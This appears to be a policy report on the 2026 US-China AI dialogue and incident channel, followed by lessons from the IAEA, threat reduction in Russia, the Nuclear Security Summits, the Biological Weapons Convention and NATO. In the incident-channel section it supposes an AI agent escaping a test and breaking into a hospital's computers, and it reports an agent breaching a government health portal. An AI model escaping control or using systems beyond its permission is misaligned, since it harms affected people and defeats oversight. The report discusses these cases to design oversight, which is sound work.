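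In May 2026, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep the most capable models away from non-state actors such as criminal groups. China spoke more broadly of promoting AI development and governance.

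The two sides also described the summit differently. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) argues that Washington presented it as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the whole relationship. This affects the AI talks because Beijing regards them as part of that relationship. Chinese officials can therefore treat new chip controls as a breach of the spirit in which the talks began, even if American officials see the controls as a separate matter.

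Officials planned the first AI talks of Trump's second term for September, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times (2026) expected the talks to cover the risks of frontier models and intellectual property protection. Chinese commentators claimed that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race.

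### Two versions of the September agreement

Bessent concentrated on the incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the Washington summit, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments published their accounts of the summit within about a day of each other. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes the eight-point consensus that included China's account.

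| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next round | By November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Warnings | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |
| Term for the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American wording |

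The texts differ only in the name. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term super intelligence, and the fact sheet said that both leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, but said that it attached importance to the American position. Chinese accounts, such as a commentary by China Economic Net (2026), kept the ordinary term.

The term "superintelligence" makes little difference while both governments use it for the same technology. But many researchers use it only for systems far beyond human ability, so a government that didn't want to report an embarrassing accident could later argue that the system involved wasn't advanced enough to count.

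The United States and China disagree more seriously about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the dialogue an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone and wanted the UN to have a central role. The two countries can exchange warnings without settling this disagreement.

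The closest common interest of the United States and China seems to be stopping others from misusing AI. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent its misuse and abuse. Bessent suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Neither government gains an advantage over the other if a criminal group gets such weapons.

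### What the dialogue is supposed to cover

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports three subjects:

- how each side tests advanced models before their release
- how to keep human judgement in command of the technology
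- a direct channel for warning of serious incidents

The two countries did not agree to work on limiting the pace of AI development. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

Comparing test methods could be useful, since China is not in the Network of safety institutes. But the White House had not published its testing framework by September, so American officials may have to decide whether to show China material they have kept from the American public. China's national standard is public, but it contains little about how Chinese officials would test an autonomous agent.

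#### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Reports of the summit do not mention a separate session of the dialogue between officials, so it is unclear whether one took place. The Korea Times had interpreted the promised "next exchange" as probably meaning the leaders' meeting itself, in which case the two governments met their deadline. If the exchange was supposed to bring technical officials together to compare tests, there is no public evidence that it happened.

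Trump and Xi had little time to discuss AI in detail. Their meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, farm exports and Iran, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

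### Human involvement in military decisions

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing two different promises. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which would leave smaller actions to machines. A drone that chooses and attacks a single vehicle on its own might break the first promise but not the second.

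No Chinese text confirms either version. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on Xinhua, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This wording could cover weapons but doesn't mention them. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement.

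Outsiders can't tell whether China accepts Bessent's account but chose not to publish it, or whether he gave a general remark by Xi a more specific meaning. The 2024 nuclear understanding is stronger evidence of agreement because both governments put it in writing.

Even a written promise would need clearer terms. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves a hundred targets in ten minutes is "involved" in each decision but has an average of six seconds to think about it. Compliance would also be very hard to check from outside, because an attack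 that a person approved can look exactly like one that nobody approved.

The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). These communications could help in an AI accident even if the governments never define human involvement, since a commander could call to say that an attack was a mistake.

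### What each side keeps off the table

#### Chips

The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said in September that advanced chips were the "crown jewels" of American technology and had not been part of the talks, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could rent computing power without buying the chips.

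Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) covered Trump's rejection, in Shenzhen, of global regulation alongside the new chip rules. The two policies conflict if the principle is that governments should leave AI alone, but not if the aim is to protect the American lead. Global rules would bind American developers, while the chip rules hold back Chinese ones.

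China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rules, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China can retaliate by restricting exports of minerals that chipmakers need. It had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University advised in May that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. But the United States would then give up something it could trade for Chinese safety commitments. That may be a small loss at present. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it was building its own supply. China would probably value access to better chips more, but the United States refuses to discuss it.

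#### Slowing down

ABP Live reported that Trump and Xi have both resisted calls from parts of the American technology industry to slow AI development. In public, Xi stresses human control, as Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* notes, while Trump stresses winning the AI race. But keeping AI under human control does not necessarily mean developing it more slowly, so Xi can sound more cautious than Trump without accepting any limit on Chinese companies.

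China has an obvious reason to refuse the plan proposed by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which would require it to slow down while it was behind and while the United States still denied it the best hardware. An agreement that froze the current gap would benefit the United States much more than China. China's objection to chip controls and its resistance to slowing down are both consistent with wanting to catch up.

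The refusal to slow down also depends partly on factual beliefs about risk. If Chinese leaders thought that the next generation of models was likely to escape human control, falling behind would seem less harmful to them. They have not said publicly how likely they think that is. A frank exchange of risk assessments would help American officials find out, even if neither side changed its policy.

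#### Global rules

The United States will not accept a dialogue that turns into international regulation, and China still prefers the UN to a system designed by Washington. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the two leaders took these positions on the same day. China gives up little by its position as long as the United States blocks the rules that China says it supports. The incident channel would be better evidence of what each side will do, because both would have to share information with each other.

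### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and gets into the computers of a Chinese hospital. The company has to notice and tell the US government. If that takes two days, a fast telephone line to Beijing will not help much. American officials then have to decide that the incident is serious enough to report and reach somebody in Beijing who can contact the hospital. They also have to give the hospital's engineers enough information to stop the agent without showing China how to attack American systems.

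Something similar has already happened to Australia, which accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal, according to VOA. Experts in the VOA report described four things that a US-China channel would need.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting by companies | Some reporting rules in China; an American system under construction | A federal duty to report in the United States; proof that China's rules cover accidents inside laboratories |
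| A threshold | An American proposal to cover threats to national security | A definition that both sides accept |
| Staff | Technical experts in both countries | A named office on each side that can answer a warning |
| Protection for sensitive information | No published arrangement | Rules on what a warning contains and how the recipient may use it |

#### Reporting by companies

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. China may be ahead, since its main AI regulations already required some reporting in early 2025. But most of those rules concern services for the public, whereas the American incidents of 2026 happened during tests. The Super Intelligence Force is still building its warning system for American companies, and the White House accord is voluntary. A company that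 fears lawsuits or a fall in its share price has a reason to delay reporting an incident.

#### A threshold

VOA's experts suggested different thresholds. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

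An agent that enters a company's website and copies nothing would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. A low threshold could produce so many warnings that officials stop reading them closely, while a high one may delay a warning until the damage is done. The American proposal to cover threats to national security leaves each government a lot of room to decide what qualifies.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries agree on common terms for AI risks and on levels of response. Having several levels would avoid the need for a single threshold. For example, technical staff could exchange a note about a minor escape, while an attack on a power grid would require an immediate call between senior officials. Melanie Sisson of Brookings similarly thinks that an incident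 affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

Common terms would matter because phrases such as "loss of control" are ambiguous. Under the narrow definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, an agent that attacks foreign computers for two days before engineers stop it would not count as a loss of control. The two governments could avoid much of the argument over definitions by working through past incidents and deciding which level each would have reached.

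Sisson also distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks. A government can admit an accident and offer help, but it is unlikely to use the channel to announce its own cyber operation, and it may not believe a rival who says an attack was an accident. The channel therefore suits accidents and criminal attacks better than attacks by either state.

#### Staff

Greer said most governments have no dedicated AI department, so it is unclear whom another country should call. Triolo thinks technical staff could work through existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The United States has such staff but has been moving some of them from the Commerce Department to the White House. China has spread responsibility for AI across several ministries. Naming an office on each side would take almost no effort and reveal few secrets, so it is a good early test of whether either government is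 serious.

#### Protection for sensitive information

A warning sent through the channel can reveal how a company's model works, which software the model broke into and how investigators found out. The recipient could use the same software weakness in its own attack. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

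The two sides could limit a first warning to what the other needs to stop the harm, such as the affected systems, the agent's behaviour and the internet addresses it uses. The model's weights and training methods would stay secret. The two sides would still need a rule against using a warning for espionage or publicity, and neither could fully enforce it. A government that broke the rule would probably receive fewer warnings afterwards, which gives it some reason to comply.

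### How much further can the talks go?

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each side expects to gain from continuing to compete. McGuire still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

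Other American analysts also have low expectations but are more optimistic about small steps. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risk the "low-hanging fruit". Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought later work could build on a modest agreement.

The Shenzhen meeting fits McGuire's view fairly well, since it produced a spoken claim about military decisions but no new published text on the incident channel. But two months is too short to prove him right. Settling the channel's details is also a different problem from limiting AI development, because each country can name a contact and agree on a form for warnings without giving up its position in the AI race.

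Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting of the year. They are expected to deal with tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, and the chip dispute may also take up time. Neither government has announced a decision on AI for Miami, and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on AI there is more likely to come from the leaders' private meeting than from the summit's joint work.

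## How have other security bodies divided money and attention?

In the five cases below, governments seldom agreed on which danger mattered most. They usually provided money when each side could fund its own priorities, but decisions stalled for years when every member had to consent.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has two main jobs. It helps countries use nuclear technology for purposes such as cancer treatment, farming and electricity ("technical cooperation"). It also inspects nuclear sites and accounts for nuclear material to check that nobody diverts it to weapons ("safeguards").

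Developing countries generally want more technical cooperation. The G77 (2009), a group of developing countries, objected when an auditor described safeguards, safety and security as the agency's core activities. It argued that the agency's main function under its statute was to promote nuclear technology, and that nuclear security (protecting material from theft and sabotage) was not a statutory function. Richer countries tend to stress safeguards. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) argued that the agency is legally required to inspect and will probably need more money to do so, because the amount of material it monitors keeps growing.

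Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) negotiate its budget every two years. The agency's staff write a draft, and a working group discusses it under one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. A committee, the governing board and finally the full membership then approve it. According to *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (Mayhew and Kirsten, 2023), the main disagreement is usually over how to balance promoting nuclear technology with work on safeguards, safety and security.

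At the IAEA, the same negotiators set the regular budget, which members must pay, and a target for the Technical Cooperation Fund, which is voluntary. Countries that want more money for safeguards need the consent of countries that want more for technical cooperation. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT* notes that raising the safeguards budget involves keeping some balance with contributions to technical cooperation.

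The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) gives these figures for 2026:

| Work | Regular operating budget | Other money expected or sought |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards and other verification | €171.4m | €40.2m |
| Technical cooperation | €31.1m for management | €129.1m for projects |
| Nuclear security | €7.3m | €43.0m |

Tying verification funding to technical cooperation funding has avoided conflict between supporters of each by keeping their budget shares almost fixed. In 2014, verification took 38 per cent of the International Atomic Energy Agency's regular operating budget and the management of technical cooperation took 7 per cent. In 2026 the shares were 39 and 7 per cent, even though the agency had taken on demanding inspections in Iran in between. Stable shares reassure both sides, but they make the budget slow to respond when one danger grows faster than another.

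Nuclear security does badly under this arrangement. Members have never agreed to fund most of it from compulsory contributions, so about 85 per cent of the planned money for 2026 had to come from donors. Findlay's *What Price Nuclear Governance?* (2016) found that voluntary money fills gaps but distorts planning, because donors' priorities differ from those in the regular budget. The agency protects its inspections from this problem by paying for them only out of the regular budget, though donors can pay for research and training on safeguards.

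Members also used a side payment. In 1971 they gave poorer countries a discount on safeguards costs, and richer countries made up the difference. The discount became harder to defend as some of those countries grew richer. By Findlay's figures, it saved its beneficiaries more than €6.1 million in 2015, including nearly €1.8 million for China. Members had agreed in the 2000s to phase it out, but gave the poorest countries about 25 years.

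Neither side has received much new money recently. Members rejected a proposal to raise the 2026–2027 budget in line with prices. This cut the planned budget by €51 million over two years. Many members also pay late. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* put unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025. Findlay proposed a "grand budgetary bargain" that would put technical cooperation, nuclear security and other core work into the regular budget, but the 2026 figures show that members have not adopted it.

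#### Did technical cooperation help countries build weapons?

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow tested this in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). They combined the agency's assistance records with yearly data on which countries were running nuclear weapons programmes. They looked separately at help with the nuclear fuel cycle, such as processing uranium and handling used fuel. Countries that received fuel-cycle assistance were more likely to have a weapons programme, in statistical models that allowed for other influences on the decision to seek a bomb.

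This doesn't prove that the assistance caused the programmes. A government that already wanted a bomb had good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle, and statistical controls can't fully correct for this. Few countries have sought nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can strongly affect the result. The study also can't show how many countries would have refused inspections if the agency had offered nothing in return.

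It does suggest that donors should distinguish between kinds of help, since a radiotherapy machine and training in reprocessing spent fuel carry very different risks. To do that, they need details of each project. The US Department of Energy reviewed 1,565 technical cooperation proposals for such risks between 1998 and 2006, but had only the project's title for 97 per cent of them.

### Threat reduction in Russia

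In 1991 the United States began paying to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons through its Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. The most urgent American worry was that poorly guarded warheads or nuclear material could reach terrorists or hostile states. In 2002 the G8, which was the G7 plus Russia, widened the effort into a Global Partnership and promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years, half of it from the United States.

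The founding statement listed four priorities without ranking them: destroying chemical weapons, dismantling old nuclear submarines, disposing of weapons-usable nuclear material, and finding work for former weapons scientists. NTI's *G8 10 Plus 10 Over 10* records that Russia put chemical weapons and submarines first, while some other countries were more interested in securing nuclear material and warheads. Nordic countries were concerned about the environment because submarines were rusting near their waters.

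Russia had its own reasons. A treaty it had joined required it to destroy about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons by a deadline, and it had said it could not afford to do so alone. Guards and fences at nuclear sites were also useful, but they meant letting foreigners into some of the country's most secret places.

The partners in the G8's Global Partnership never had to agree on which priority came first, because each donor earmarked its own money. Donors chose their projects, negotiated agreements with Russia and often hired their own contractors. Canada, for example, promised up to C$1 billion and spent some of it on dismantling submarines, while Germany paid for equipment at plants that destroyed chemical weapons. Russia could refuse access to a site and a donor could refuse to pay for a project, so work went ahead only where both agreed.

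The Arms Control Association's *Kananaskis at Five* assessed the first five years:

- **Nuclear material:** Donors had committed about $4.3 billion to nuclear weapons and material security. They had improved security at 75 per cent of the sites of concern, including all 50 Russian navy nuclear sites.
- **Chemical weapons:** Donors had contributed about $2.1 billion, and Russia had destroyed 22 per cent of its stockpile.
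- **Submarines:** Russia had scrapped 148 of its 198 retired nuclear submarines. The partnership had paid for 39 of them, at about $7 million each.

Some of this work began before 2002, so the partnership wasn't responsible for all of it. Russia destroyed the last of its declared chemical stockpile in 2017. A few months later, the nerve-agent attack on a former Russian spy in England raised serious doubts about whether Russia had declared its whole stockpile.

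Earmarking caused two problems. Donors paid slowly, and Russian officials complained that they could not plan projects around money that arrived unpredictably. By the halfway point, donors had spent about $7.9 billion, or 41 per cent of their pledges. France had spent 14 per cent and Italy 3 per cent.

Russia and its donors also counted the aid differently. A Russian audit official said that partners had provided $298 million for chemical weapons destruction, about a seventh of the Arms Control Association's figure. Most of the gap was money that donors had paid directly to their own contractors instead of through Russian ministries. This gave donors control over the spending, but it left Russia feeling that it had received much less than promised.

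Work that either side disliked or found legally difficult fell behind. Disputes over who would pay for an accident delayed plutonium disposal, even though donors had named it a priority. Russia allowed no foreign access to its military biological sites, so donors could not fund work on what may have been one of the greater dangers. The American programme's main agreement with Russia lapsed in 2013, and the other G8 members suspended Russia the next year after it seized Crimea. The Global Partnership has continued mostly in other countries.

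### The Nuclear Security Summits

President Barack Obama called the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in 2010 to get other leaders to treat nuclear terrorism as urgent. Many of them had little nuclear material and worried more about development or existing nuclear arsenals. Some non-aligned countries also feared that an invitation-only meeting would make rules for everyone else. The organisers largely avoided discussing arsenals by concentrating on civilian material, although more than four-fifths of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material is in military hands.

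The nuclear security summits relied on voluntary pledges. *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Davenport, 2018) describes how each leader could bring a "house gift", a national promise such as giving up a stock of highly enriched uranium. From 2012, groups of countries also offered "gift baskets", joint promises on one problem. A country that cared about smuggling could join a group on that and stay out of one on cybersecurity. Countries didn't have to negotiate a common ranking of problems, and no single country could stop the others from making pledges.

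The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* counts 13 gift baskets in 2012, 14 in 2014 and 21 in 2016. In 2012, 48 of the 53 participating countries joined at least one. Each summit also reviewed progress on earlier promises, so governments had two years to act before facing other leaders again.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that countries took more than 935 actions to strengthen nuclear security through the summit process. That total gives equal weight to actions of very different value, and some would have happened without a summit. A better measure is how many countries still held at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material, since thieves cannot steal it from a country that has none. The Nuclear Security Index, which ranks countries on how well they protect such material, counted 32 in 2012 and 24 in 2016.

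The summits also helped bring a treaty amendment into force in May 2016. It requires members to protect nuclear material inside their own borders as well as in transit. But NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016) noted that the treaty was still neither universal nor fully implemented. Russia, which had more nuclear material than any other country, did not attend the last summit.

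The Nuclear Security Summits ended in 2016, leaving action plans for five international organisations and a Nuclear Security Contact Group of officials. Gill (2020), in *Coming Full Circle*, considers the Contact Group the most noteworthy means of follow-up. The European Leadership Network's *After NSS Glamour Sustainability Questions Linger* had already raised doubts about whether the work would last, and later events suggest those doubts were reasonable. The 2023 Nuclear Security Index found that security was getting worse in several countries with large stocks of nuclear material, and an IAEA ministerial conference in 2024 failed to agree on a declaration.

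The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Security Summits Welcoming Strangers Bearing Gifts* treats opt-in pledges as a promising model and notes that a global health initiative copied it. The record supports that view for tasks a willing country can finish, such as shipping out its last uranium. It is less encouraging for guarding and training, which are never finished and cost money every year.

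### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a very large secret weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992. In 1994, members began work on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the convention.

European governments mainly wanted a way to check compliance, but the United States doubted that inspections would work. Many developing countries wanted the protocol to carry out the convention's tenth article, which promises the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Iran, China and others also objected to the Australia Group, an informal club of mostly Western countries that coordinates export controls on germs and laboratory equipment. Western governments refused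 to weaken those controls.

Negotiators combined these demands in a text of about 200 pages. Countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept some visits, and face an investigation if another member accused them of cheating. A new organisation would run the system and promote scientific cooperation. Every member had to accept the whole text, because the talks worked by consensus.

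In July 2001 the United States rejected the text and said no amendment would fix it. American officials argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat, because a small laboratory can make a biological weapon with equipment that also makes vaccines. They also thought visits would expose biodefence work and drug companies' commercial secrets. Supporters replied that visits did not have to be foolproof to make cheating harder. At the end of the year, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the members suspended their review conference.

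The members then spent two decades mostly exchanging information. Only around half file the annual declarations they have all promised to make. At their 2022 review conference, they agreed to expand the convention's support staff from three people to four. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has inspectors, which the convention lacks, and employs about 500 people.

The same conference set up a working group on seven subjects, including verification and scientific cooperation. In December 2024 the group came close to creating one body to promote cooperation and another to review new science, but could not reach consensus. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The convention still has no verification system, and its next full review is due by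 the end of 2027.

Because the biological weapons talks linked inspections to technology sharing, countries that disliked either one could block both. The IAEA avoids this problem because it already has a budget and staff. When its members disagree, they usually keep something close to last year's arrangement, but the biological weapons negotiators had no existing arrangement to keep.

### NATO

NATO's members agree that they should defend one another, but have argued since the 1950s about who should pay. American governments want Europe to spend more. Members near Russia want tanks and air defence on their borders, and southern members worry more about terrorism and instability across the Mediterranean.

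Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) why large allies tend to pay a disproportionate share of the cost of defence. Deterrence protects every member, so a small country benefits from a large ally's forces whether or not it pays for them. Each country buys defence only until another unit costs more than it is worth to that country.

Suppose a unit of defence costs 20, and the larger of two allies values one more unit at 100 minus the number the alliance already has. The smaller ally is a quarter of the size and values each unit a quarter as much. The larger ally buys 80 units, since the next would be worth only 20 to it. The smaller ally would have bought 20 units if it were alone, but it buys none because it already benefits from the larger ally's 80. The best total for the two together is 84 units, where one more is worth 16 to the larger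 ally and 4 to the smaller, which together equal its cost. The larger ally therefore pays for everything, and the alliance still has slightly too little defence.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on 14 NATO members, using figures for 1964. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7 per cent. Across all 14, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean the rankings matched exactly. The main exception was Portugal, which had one of the smallest economies but spent 7.7 per cent, largely because it was fighting colonial wars in Africa. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.73.

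They found no such imbalance in spending on shared facilities such as airfields and pipelines. Members had agreed in advance what percentage of these costs each would pay, so a small country could not leave the bill to a larger one.

Later research limited the theory. Todd Sandler and colleagues pointed out that armed forces also bring benefits a country does not share with its allies, such as guarding its own borders. They found that the link between size and burden weakened after the late 1960s, when NATO began to rely less on the American nuclear threat and more on conventional forces. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer (2015) found that most of the smaller allies did free ride, but did not find that the smallest did so the most.

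#### Spending targets

In 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, NATO members pledged to move towards spending 2 per cent of national income on defence within ten years, and a fifth of that on major equipment and related research. Three of the 28 members met the 2 per cent target then. Fewer than ten did in 2021, but the number rose quickly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and NATO expected all its members with armed forces to meet the target in 2025. The target gave governments a common measure and made it embarrassing to fall short, though fear of Russia probably did more to raise spending.

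In June 2025 NATO members agreed on a new spending target of 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5 per cent of GDP must go on core defence, and up to 1.5 per cent can cover related needs, including infrastructure, cyber defence, civil preparedness and the arms industry.

These figures are mainly about how much members should spend, with little on what they should buy. A country can raise its defence spending by increasing soldiers' pensions, which count towards the total. In 2025 Italian politicians suggested counting a planned bridge to Sicily towards the new target. Spain instead started from the forces NATO had asked it to supply, and said it could provide them for 2.1 per cent of national income.

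Besides setting a target for defence spending as a percentage of GDP, NATO has a planning process that assigns each member particular forces to provide. A member can't veto its own assignment if all the others agree to it. But members face no penalty for missing their assignments, and most assignments are secret, so voters hear much more about the spending target.

### Which mechanisms suit AI?

| Mechanism | Main example | What it does well | Main weakness | Closest equivalent in AI |
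|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied budgets | IAEA | Gives both sides a stable share | Shares hardly move when dangers change | None on a similar scale |
| Donor earmarks | Global Partnership | Lets donors with different aims fund work at the same time | Neglects unpopular work, and money arrives late | The Alignment Project |
| Small-group pledges | Nuclear Security Summits | Lets willing countries act at once | Leaves out the unwilling and fades without regular meetings | Safety promises that companies made in Seoul |
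| Consensus rules | Biological Weapons Convention | Gives every member a say | One member can stop everything | UN talks on autonomous weapons |
| Numerical targets | NATO | Makes total effort easy to compare | Rewards spending, whatever it buys | The proposal to spend a third of research budgets on safety |

Several of the conditions behind these disputes also apply to AI. Developing countries want the technology and richer ones want checks on it, as at the IAEA. AI also has both civilian and military uses, rivals fear inspections, and some safety work benefits countries that did not pay for it.

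Earmarks and small-group pledges seem easiest to use for AI, because neither requires governments to agree on which risk is worst. Work that no donor wants to fund would still need support, which could come from a modest common budget with a rule like the IAEA's that donors cannot pay for inspections.

AI differs most from the older cases in who holds the resources. Governments owned the warheads, submarines and chemical weapons, and parliaments vote on NATO members' defence budgets. In AI, private companies hold most of the chips, models and expertise, so a pledge by governments alone would redirect only a small part of total AI safety effort.

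The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest match on the role of private firms, which do much of the world's biological research and manufacturing. Drug companies had no vote in the protocol talks, but their concern about trade secrets became part of the American case against the protocol. AI companies have more political influence and are harder to replace, so negotiators would be wise to agree with them early on what inspectors may see.

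Governments can direct private money by making tests a condition of selling a model, as the European Union does for some risks, or by charging the industry for supervision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. A fee of 0.1 per cent on $500 billion of AI investment would raise $500 million a year, more than five times the combined regular budgets of the British and American institutes. A regulator funded by fees may become too close to the companies that pay them, so the law would have to set the fee and prevent the companies from choosing how the regulator spends it.

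Threat reduction also depended on a bargain that the United States and China do not have. Russia needed money in 2002 and accepted foreign visitors to get it. China can pay for its own safety research and wants advanced chips, which the United States will not discuss. Donor earmarks suit poorer countries better, because outside money could pay for testers and security staff they could not otherwise afford.

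Progress was also easier to count in the older cases. A donor could watch workers cut up a submarine, which permanently removed it from service. A safeguard that works on one AI model may fail on the next, and developers release new models within months. The partners in Russia could plan for a ten-year period, but an AI fund with a fixed list of projects would probably need to review the list at least once a year.
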